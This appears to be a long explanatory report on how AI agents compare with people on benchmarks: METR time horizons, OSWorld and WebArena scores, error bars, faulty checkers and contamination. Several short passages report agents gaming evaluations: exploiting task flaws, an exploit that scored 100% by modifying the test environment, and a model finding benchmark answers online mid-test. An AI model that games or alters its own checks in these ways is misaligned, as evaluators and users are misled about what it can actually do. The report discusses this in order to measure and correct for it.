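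Returning screenshots faster did not speed Astra up. The researchers built a system that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds, but Astra's average time at low effort rose from 90 to 99 seconds. Some screenshots arrived before the program had responded to the action. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and had to request another.

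The harness affects speed too. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% in 74 seconds with a simple harness and 75.6% in 145 seconds with OpenAI's Codex harness. At medium and high effort, the simple harness was faster and more accurate.

### The price of a finished job

AI agents can now do short desktop tasks cheaply. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at $0.11 per task, and Astra reached the same score in almost the same time at $0.71 per task.

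Longer jobs cost more, but an agent's attempt can still be much cheaper than a person's time. Astra at high effort cost $7.39 per OSWorld 2.0 task, while 1.6 hours of human work costs $48 at an illustrative wage of $30 an hour.

However, the $7.39 is the cost of one attempt, which may not finish the task. Agents with partial scores close to Astra's have finished between about 28% and 42% of the tasks on this benchmark. If Astra finishes a third, each finished task costs about $22, and someone also has to spend time checking which tasks it finished.

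## How long a human task can an agent finish?

Agents finish most short software tasks but fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time, was about an hour for the best public model in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The growth rate is more certain than any single estimate because METR has timed people on very few of its longest tasks.

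### How METR calculates a horizon

The original calculation used 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues give five examples, along with the time each took people:

- picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds)
- finding a simple fact on Wikipedia (1 minute)
- fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes)
- working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then writing a script to do it (56 minutes)
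- making a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster (8 hours)

Each task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful human runs or, for 21 of the original tasks, a researcher's estimate.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task, down from eight. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so METR sets a pass mark for tasks with a continuous score. On HCAST, the pass mark is the baseliners' own target score. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so a fair number of the experts would have failed too. Reviewers also look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the task, and re-score them.

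Some tasks are close variants of one another, and a large family of variants could dominate the result, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. A family of nine tasks then counts three times as much as a task with no variants, rather than nine times.

The last step is to fit a curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂*h* − log₂*t*)))

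Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to the human time and the agent's success rate on each task. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The formula uses logarithms because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. It assumes that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion.

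Take an invented agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6. On a task that takes people 2 hours, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × (3 − 1))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) ≈ 77%.

The same curve gives its chances on other tasks.

| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

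*t* = 8 / 2^(ln 4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.6 hours.

For an employer who can tolerate one failure in five, this is therefore a 1.6-hour agent. In the 2025 paper, real agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, much like the invented agent's. The difference can be larger, as with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That factor of almost 11 implies a β of about 0.4.

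Many jobs need a success rate much higher than 80%. The invented agent's 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR publishes its estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives no 99% horizons for real agents. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, since an agent that should fail one time in a hundred would fail all of those.

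### What an eight-hour horizon means

The eight hours are the time a person would need, not the agent's running time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look things up less and often write a program in one go.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular eight-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with those. Someone who gives such an agent the same kind of job every week may find that it always succeeds or always fails.

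METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into short, independent tasks. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but the horizons themselves were much longer or shorter, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on software could have a horizon of only a few minutes on other work.

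Finally, the human time is how long a newcomer takes. METR found that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers on its own code. If that held for longer jobs, a maintainer would finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. The ratio comes from only four issues, but it is reason enough not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an experienced employee's work.

### From one hour to 27

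GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of frontier models doubled roughly every seven months from then until early 2025. They also compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by OpenAI's later o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with GPT-4's 8, though it was failing at harder tasks.

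In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, moved to different testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows the time horizons of five of these models in minutes.

| Model | First estimate | January 2026 estimate | Confidence interval for the January estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
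| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Some of these changes are large. GPT-5's result rose 55% even though the model was the same. Most of the change came from the new tasks and from chance, and less came from the testing software.

The trend became steeper because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks can apparently change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

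Claude Opus 4.6 came next. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 could already do nearly everything in it. A curve can locate the 50% point accurately only if there are enough tasks both shorter and longer than that point. The low end of the interval is no higher than the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

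But that overstates the uncertainty about which of the two models is better. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the long tasks happen to be unusually easy, every model's estimate rises. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's position on it.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) puts the last measurement at 17 hours and says that the benchmark then "ran out".

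METR published its replacement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons double about every 3.6 months.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace of seven months. In January, METR had already calculated doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two. The November update therefore confirms that growth has been faster than the long-run trend, but it is not good evidence that growth accelerated further during 2026.

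A cruder calculation gives a slightly slower pace. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. The two endpoints come from different tasks, so this pace may not exactly match a trend fitted to many models.

Cotra's forecasts show how easy it is to overreact to a single measurement. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result in early March, she thought her January forecasts for software were much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November are close to her original guess, although the harder tasks may be lowering the figure.

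If the trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, after another 2.6 doublings. At the November pace, that would take about nine and a half months and happen in the autumn of 2027. The 2025 paper's central forecast was mid-2029, with even odds of 2027 or earlier if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 persisted. These dates apply to tidy software tasks at a 50% success rate, and the trend is based on only a few years of data and could change.

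### Measured hours and estimated hours

Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had measured human times, and METR's newest tasks are longer still. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. A horizon of 27 hours therefore depends at least partly on people's estimates of how long a task would take.

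Estimated human task times can distort how fast time horizons appear to grow, as well as how long they appear to be. Kwa and colleagues found this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real issues in open-source software. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. This is probably because the annotators underestimated times for the easiest tasks more than for the others, relative to how long METR's contractors took.

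Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes the horizon seem to grow faster than it does. In a hypothetical case, a weak model can do tasks that take people 20 minutes and a strong one can do tasks that take two hours, so the horizon has grown sixfold. If annotators label the 20-minute tasks as five minutes but label the two-hour tasks correctly, it seems to have grown 24-fold. Overestimating long tasks would also make recent progress look too fast, while underestimating them would hide some of it.

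ErnestScribbler tested how much such uncertainty matters by carrying it through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two baseliners changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That alone would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The curve may also be the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,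 although both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lay in the flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour lay beyond it, so some of the rise between them took less improvement than the chart suggests. The flat stretch may also help explain why the estimates for GPT-4 fell by 35% to 57% when the tasks changed, since a flat curve makes it hard to locate the point where success crosses 50%. The growth from one hour to 12 hours came after the flat stretch, so Fithian's result doesn't account for it.

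*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects instead that a fixed 50% success threshold is too demanding on long tasks. People often fail these tasks too, and an agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks when baseliners succeed on only 30% has arguably done better. The post compares each agent with the baseliners' success rate and finds that time horizons grew much faster, for models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR's pay scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks, so their success rate may be too easy to match. Time horizons measured this way also become extreme as agents improve, because an agent that beat people at every task length would have no finite horizon.

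### Witkin's case against the chart

Witkin rejects METR's benchmark entirely and says it is hard to say what of substance anyone can learn from it. His objections concern the people METR timed, the tasks it gave them, and the possibility that models had already seen the answers.

HCAST's human data came from 140 people, recruited mainly through the professional network of METR's staff. Witkin counts about three successful runs per HCAST task in the 2025 paper. He argues that no one can generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers as a whole.

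He is right about that, but METR needs only a narrower claim. Kwa and colleagues state that a horizon is always relative to the baseliners' skill and context. They also tested how small samples affect the trend by multiplying each task's human time by a random factor drawn from the spread they observed between baseliners. With this and the other sources of noise they tested, the forecast date for a one-month horizon stayed within a range of about two years. Across well over a hundred tasks, overestimates and underestimates of human time are likely to offset each other.

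A bias shared by all the tasks wouldn't average out. Suppose METR's acquaintances work twice as fast as typical engineers. Measured against typical engineers, every task would take twice as long and every agent's horizon would double. The doubling time would stay the same, because the factor of two cancels when one horizon is divided by another. Witkin's objection therefore seriously weakens a statement such as "Opus 4.6 can do 12 hours of an engineer's work" but has much less effect on the claim that horizons double every few months.

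Witkin also points out that METR paid people by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. That would lengthen the human times and make the agents look better. Bonuses partly offset this incentive. The fastest person on each task received their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. At $80 an hour, being fastest on a task that averaged two hours earned a $160 bonus, as much as working two extra hours. People with no chance of being fastest had less reason to hurry.

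Witkin criticizes the tasks mostly by quoting METR. The 2025 paper lists five ways its tasks differ from real work: a program can score them, they involve no other agents, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment doesn't change much unless the agent changes it. The researchers turned differences like these into 16 "messiness" factors and rated every task that took people at least a minute on them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

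METR replies that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner halves. That supports the trend, but models did worse on messier tasks even after allowing for length, which supports Witkin's point about the level. METR now says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economic work. The 30% figure covers models from early 2025 and before, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do with messy tasks today. Even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score, which leaves out much of an engineer's daily work.

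Witkin's third objection is contamination, meaning that the solutions may have been in the models' training data. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in the 2025 analysis and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Contamination could bias even the growth rate if newer models have memorised more of the answers than older ones.

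The best evidence that memorised answers did not inflate the agents' time horizons by a large factor comes from a test on METR's own repository, whose issues were not contaminated in this way. Agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict. They should have done worse if the inflation were large. But the test was very small, so this is weak evidence.

### RE-Bench and the time allowed

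A time horizon is measured by whether an agent succeeds at fixed tasks. Another approach is to leave the goal open and compare how far humans and agents get in a given time. The winner can then depend on how much time they have, as Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR showed in 2024 with RE-Bench.

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks, and the goal in each is to get the highest score possible. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Agents could divide the same total time into several shorter attempts and keep the best result.

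With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Reporting only one of these results would have misled readers about the other two.

The agents of 2024 could produce and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, so they had results while an expert was still reading the code. In one case an agent wrote a faster program for a graphics chip than any of the experts did. But extra time helped the agents less than it helped people. The agents mostly spent it on fresh attempts, while people could learn from what had gone wrong earlier.

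Nobody worked for 32 hours in the 32-hour comparison. The human result is the best of several eight-hour attempts, which favours the human side, as in *AppSci-Bench*. But one expert with four eight-hour days might have gone further than any of four experts with one day each.

The experts could also use AI tools. *WeirdML time horizons*, which bases its horizons on estimates for a researcher working without AI, notes that such tools would make people faster and so lower METR's horizons for the same model. But METR always counts the RE-Bench tasks as eight hours, so on those tasks the tools would instead raise the average human score that an agent has to reach to pass.

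### The same question in dollars

In July 2026, METR switched its measure from hours to money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only on budgets below that horizon.

The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

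Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that passed checking. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would gain about 4% for $10,000. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best of these models was worth using only for small improvements.

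As in RE-Bench, agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones. The human cost is very uncertain, though, and the comparison may be unfair to the agents because they started from a record that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. If the easy gains came first, the next 1% would also cost people more than their average of $2,500. Stronger models have since been released.

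In METR's November update, which is more favourable to the agents, Kinniment and colleagues report that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on its coding and optimization tasks. The optimization tasks, like those in RE-Bench and the speedrun, involve making a program faster or raising a score. This finding is in one way more solid than the 27-hour figure, because it compares the models' results directly with people's and doesn't depend on an estimate of how long a person would take.

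People could still win on some tasks, or with a larger budget. A model that beats the people METR tested has not necessarily beaten the best specialist in the field, who may be the person a company would hire to speed up its most expensive program. Coding and optimization also suit agents unusually well, because agents can automatically measure their progress after every attempt. Newsroom America reports that the models still fell short of people on tasks that called for more judgment.

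## How much of a measured gap could be error?

A gap of a few points between people and agents may be entirely error. Chance alone can shift the difference between two OSWorld scores by about six points in either direction, and faulty checkers, selective baselines and training on similar tasks can shift it further. Claude Fable 5's 14-point lead over the OSWorld students is too large for the choice of tasks to explain. It also remains after several plausible corrections for checker errors, which would erase Simular's quarter-point lead.

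### The luck of the tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool. If each task is pass or fail, the typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The students' 72.36% on 369 tasks has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the interval is ±4.6 points, or roughly 68% to 77%.

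The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Simular's agent, at 72.6%, leads the students by 0.24 ± 6.5 points, so the two are indistinguishable. Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, leads them by 13.6 ± 5.8 points if it attempted 361 tasks, so even the low end of the range is a lead of about eight points.

These intervals assume that the tasks are independent and that the students and agents attempted comparable sets, but neither assumption is quite true. The students were tested on the original OSWorld and the agents on the revised version, and formulas for chance error cannot correct for this difference.

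Confidence intervals are too narrow if they treat related tasks as independent. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and an agent that can do one variant of a template can probably do the others. If the tasks were independent, the best agent's 74.3% would have an interval of ±3.0 points. If all the variants of a template passed or failed together, the benchmark would effectively have only 241 tasks, and the interval would be about ±5.5 points. Miller proposes calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. On real data, this method raised the standard error by 10% for one reading test and tripled it for another.

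The students attempted only 170 WebArena tasks, so their score has an interval of ±6.2 points. Their four-point lead over the best agent therefore has an interval of ±7 or ±8 points and could easily be due to chance.

Running the agent again reduces the error less than adding tasks does. Yutori lists a version of Simular's agent that made one attempt per task and averaged 66.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula above gives a standard error of 2.5 points for a single run. Variation between runs therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variance (1.1² / 2.5²). The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and rerunning the same tasks can't reduce it.

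Variation between runs matters more when many teams are trying to pass the same human score. Suppose ten agents each average 71% on OSWorld, with the same standard deviation of 1.1 points. Each has about an 11% chance of beating the students' 72.36% in a single run. The chance that at least one of them does is about two in three, so the first agent to pass the students may just have been the luckiest.

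Gaps between models in a ranking could also be error. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After correcting for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Comparing task by task

If humans and agents attempt the same tasks, an analyst can compare their results task by task instead of comparing two averages. Tasks that both pass or both fail then drop out of the comparison.

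Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested GPT-5.5 with and without written guidance on 165 WebArena tasks. With a limit of 25 steps, it completed 63 tasks with the guidance and 57 without it. The guidance won 20 tasks and lost 14, a net gain of 3.6 points. The standard error of that gain is

√(20 + 14 − 6² / 165) / 165 ≈ 3.5 points,

which gives an interval of ±6.9. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would have given ±10.4. The guidance may still have made no difference, since a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would occur about 39% of the time by chance.

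Comparing scores task by task narrows the interval around the gap most when the same tasks are hard for both sides. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy are often hard for agents, so this method may help less when comparing people with agents than when comparing two similar models.

The tasks that only the agent or only the humans passed are informative even when they leave the interval wide. Simular's agent led the students by less than one task out of 369. If it had passed 11 tasks that the students failed and failed 10 that they passed, it would have been a close substitute for them. If those counts had been 51 and 50, the lead would have been the same size, but an employer could have gained a lot by giving some tasks to the agent and others to the students.

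This method requires the result of every human attempt, and humans and agents must be tested on the same version of the tasks. A new human study on the revised OSWorld could meet both requirements.

### The luck of the people

A human score also depends on who took the test. WebArena's five graduate students attempted an average of 34 tasks each. If one of them failed a task, the task may have been hard or that student may have been bad at it, and there is no way to tell which from a single attempt. *AppSci-Bench* used two baseliners per task, which is a little better, but a disagreement between two people still gives only a rough idea of how much skill matters.

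Suppose graduate students' success rates on WebArena vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. Choosing five of them at random adds an error of

8 / √5 ≈ 3.6 points

to the average. The interval around the students' 78% then grows from ±6 to about ±9. Giving the same five students thousands of tasks would not bring it below ±7, because they might all be unusually strong or weak. Recruiting 25 students would cut this part of the interval to about ±3.

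A confidence interval should reflect how the result might vary with different people as well as different tasks. One way to calculate it is to simulate repeating the study many times. A program draws five students at random from the original five, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and draws the tasks in the same way. It calculates the average score, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If each student attempted different tasks, the program has to keep each student's attempts together.

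This technique is called bootstrapping. Miller considers it unnecessary for ordinary benchmark scores, except when the sampling is complicated, as it is in a study of people and tasks. Resampling only the tasks would treat the five students as the only people of interest. Even resampling both people and tasks tends to give intervals that are too narrow with five people, since so few may not show how much graduate students vary. A better design has several people attempt each task and each person attempt many tasks, so that skill can be separated from difficulty.

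### Correct work marked wrong

Checkers sometimes reject correct work, and a larger sample doesn't remove that error. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded agent runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts to be wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. In another 4.7%, the task was broken.

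One WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery. The share of failures recorded in error varied between benchmarks. It was none of 24 on WorkArena, which tests office workflows, 10 of 57 (17.5%) on OSWorld, and 5 of 23 (21.7%) each on WebArena and AssistantBench, which tests research on the open web.

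The share of verdicts judged wrong also depends on who reviews them. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one of the human groups.

Gan and colleagues found a similar problem in their WebArena tests. In each of four settings, 9 to 14 of the results marked as failures (8% to 11%) turned out on review to be successes. Correcting them added 5 to 8 points to GPT-5.5's score.

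Suppose 15.3% of each side's failures in the OSWorld comparison were actually successes. Correcting them would raise Claude Fable 5's score from 86.0% to 88.1% and the students' from 72.4% to 76.6%, shrinking the lead from 13.6 to about 11.5 points. When the error rate is the same on both sides, correcting for it shrinks the gap by that same percentage and cannot reverse it.

Nobody has measured the rate for people, though, and other assumptions give different answers. The leads in this table were calculated before rounding.

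| Assumption | Claude Fable 5 | Students | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.0% | 72.4% | 13.6 points |
| 15.3% of failures are wrong on both sides | 88.1% | 76.6% | 11.5 points |
| Checkers reject the same share of correct work on both sides | 88.1% | 74.2% | 14.0 points |
| 15.3% of the agent's failures and 30% of the students' are wrong | 88.1% | 80.7% | 7.5 points |

In the third row, the lead grows because the agent did more correct work, so the checkers had more to reject by mistake. If 2.1 of its 88.1 points were wrongly marked as failures, the checkers rejected 2.4% of its correct work. Adding the same share back to the students' score raises it to only 74.2%.

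The fourth row uses an invented rate for the students, but there is good reason to expect theirs to be higher. Dong and colleagues took their OSWorld runs from the revised benchmark, while the students took the original, before XLANG Lab repaired checkers that, for example, rejected spreadsheet formulas equivalent to the expected one. However, agents are more likely to solve a task with a script that the checker's author never considered, which could make checkers more likely to reject their correct work.

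### Wrong work marked correct

Checkers also pass bad work, which raises the score of whoever submitted it. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often this happens.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers of six benchmarks with solutions whose correctness could be established independently. Some checkers were too strict and others too lenient, but leniency was more common. Of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, 33 accepted at least one solution that skipped a step or had a slightly wrong value. Another 23 gave full marks to an agent that did nothing, because the correct outcome left the database unchanged and the benchmark checked nothing else. On 36 of 106 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the reference solution still got full marks after the researchers removed part of it.

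One of the worst scoring errors was in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. One task required sorting transactions by customer, but its checker gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

These counts show where wrong work can pass, but an agent may never submit the faulty solutions that the researchers tried, so the counts don't measure how many of its passes are wrong. If 5% of Claude Fable 5's passes on OSWorld were false and none of the students' were, its lead after the correction for wrong failures would fall from 11.5 to about 7 points.

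False passes could well be more common for agents than for people. An agent can inspect files, call hidden functions and sometimes alter the system that scores it, while a baseliner clicking through a program rarely has the means or a reason to do so. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding and terminal benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify.

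*OSWORLD 2.0* describes a pre-release search for loopholes that would let a wrong answer pass, using manual review, adversarial tests and agents' own runs. In its example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a checker that tested only the stops along the way would accept a driving route.

### People and tasks left out

Some errors come from what developers remove before calculating the scores.

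Leaving out people who failed makes human performance look better, as with ARC-AGI-3's median among completers and METR's task times. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify their summary of human performance if it is neither an average nor the measure they use for the model. Reporting the success rate among all participants alongside the completers' median would be even more useful.

Dropping tasks because people failed them also raises the human score. Developers often have a good reason, since a failed task may be impossible or unclear, but they may also drop tasks that are merely hard.

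Suppose people have a 90% chance of completing each of 50 easy tasks and a 50% chance on each of 50 hard ones, so their expected score is 70%. A developer has one person try each task and keeps only the tasks that person completes. On average, 45 easy tasks and 25 hard ones remain, and new people would score about 76% on them. If the developer reports the original attempts as the baseline, the human score is 100%. Selecting tasks added about 6 points, and reusing the original attempts added another 24.

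Keeping only tasks that current models failed also inflates the measured human lead, and some of that lead disappears on a retest even if the models haven't improved. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of solving each task. If the developer keeps only the tasks it fails on its first try, its initial score on them is zero. When the same agent tries them again, it will score about 50%, which a reader could mistake for a dramatic improvement.

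Developers can also choose the settings that suit their agent. OpenAI first reported 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified for GPT-5.3-Codex, then 74.0% after adding an option that kept screenshots at their original resolution. That setting moved the model from eight points below the students to nearly two points above them. The higher score is probably the better measure of what the model can do, but the students took the test under only one set of conditions.

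### Practice on the test

Contamination can come from training on a benchmark's tasks, their solutions, or very similar work. Human baseliners rarely get such practice, so contamination tends to make agents look better relative to people than they would on unfamiliar tasks.

Benchmark solutions can reach an agent in several ways. Xie and colleagues publish the recorded runs behind the verified OSWorld scores, including successful solutions. Researchers need these recordings to check the scores, but a developer could also train on them, deliberately or by accident, though their being public doesn't prove that anyone has. Dong and colleagues warn that in company settings, developers may reuse evaluation logs as training data, or the files an agent searches may contain the answers.

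An agent can also find the answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4, it blocked websites containing the benchmark's answers, using a longer list than it had for GPT-5.2. Blocking websites reduces the problem only if the list is complete, and it doesn't remove answers that a model learned in training.

The clearest way to measure the effect is to write new tasks and test both sides again:

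exposure effect = (agent's old score − agent's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score).

An agent may score lower on new tasks simply because they are harder. Subtracting the drop in people's scores corrects for this. If an agent falls from 85% on the old tasks to 70% on the new ones, and people fall from 75% to 70%, exposure to the old tasks accounts for about 10 of the agent's 15 lost points.

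*LiveBrowseComp* comes closest to measuring how much memorised answers raise agents' scores on web research. Its questions concern very recent facts, however, so the agents' drop of 25 to 40 points reflects the loss of ordinary background knowledge as well as of any memorised answers. For software tasks, the best evidence is METR's small test on its own repository, which showed no sign of a large effect from memorisation.

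Some practice is legitimate. XLANG Lab wrote in July 2025 that the leading models owed their success mainly to extensive recordings of people using computers. Learning from these recordings is more like job training than memorising an exam, and it will benefit employers whose work resembles the benchmark. People also improve with practice, as in Yin and colleagues' browser study. A fair comparison would use either tasks that are new to both people and models or people who have had time to learn the software.

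### Reading one "above human" claim

Simular (2025) announced in December that its agent "Outperforms Humans on OSWorld Benchmark", scoring 72.6% compared with 72.36% for humans. It also called the result a breakthrough in operating computers "with human-like reliability".

The interval around that lead is ±6.5 points before allowing for differences between people. The agent also chose from ten attempts at each task. The single-attempt version, which used only Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 66.0%, 6.4 points below the students. That deficit is only borderline significant, with an interval of about ±6.4 points.

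The agent took the revised test, while the students took the old one. Epoch AI warns that correcting faulty tasks can create a "spurious appearance of improved model capability". If 15.3% of the agent's failures and 30% of the students' failures were marked wrongly, the agent would be about 4 points behind the students. The agent may also have benefited from training on similar tasks, whereas the students were new to the software.

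The published scores support the narrower claim that, by December 2025, an agent that could try each short desktop task ten times and submit one result scored about as well as computer science students using unfamiliar programs for the first time. They don't show how reliable the agent is, because choosing among ten attempts hides how often a single attempt fails.

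## How does agent work compare with paid professionals' work?

By July 2026, the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index had matched or beaten a freelancer's work on about one project in six. On GDPval, which uses shorter office tasks, the best agent had matched or beaten experts in 71% of comparisons by December 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so most of this difference comes from the benchmarks rather than the agents.

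Both benchmarks use a finished piece of professional work as the baseline, and people judge whether the agent's version is at least as good.

This design avoids some of the trouble METR had with its baseliners, since nobody has to keep contractors working on tasks that bore them. However, it gives no human success rate, because the set includes only tasks that someone finished and people therefore score 100% by construction. A second freelancer with the same brief might do worse than the first, and the published rates don't show how often that would happen.

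### Projects that freelancers had already finished

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects collected by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs and sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each.

Each project consists of a client's brief, any files the client supplied and the freelancer's finished work. In one project, the client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The freelancer had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

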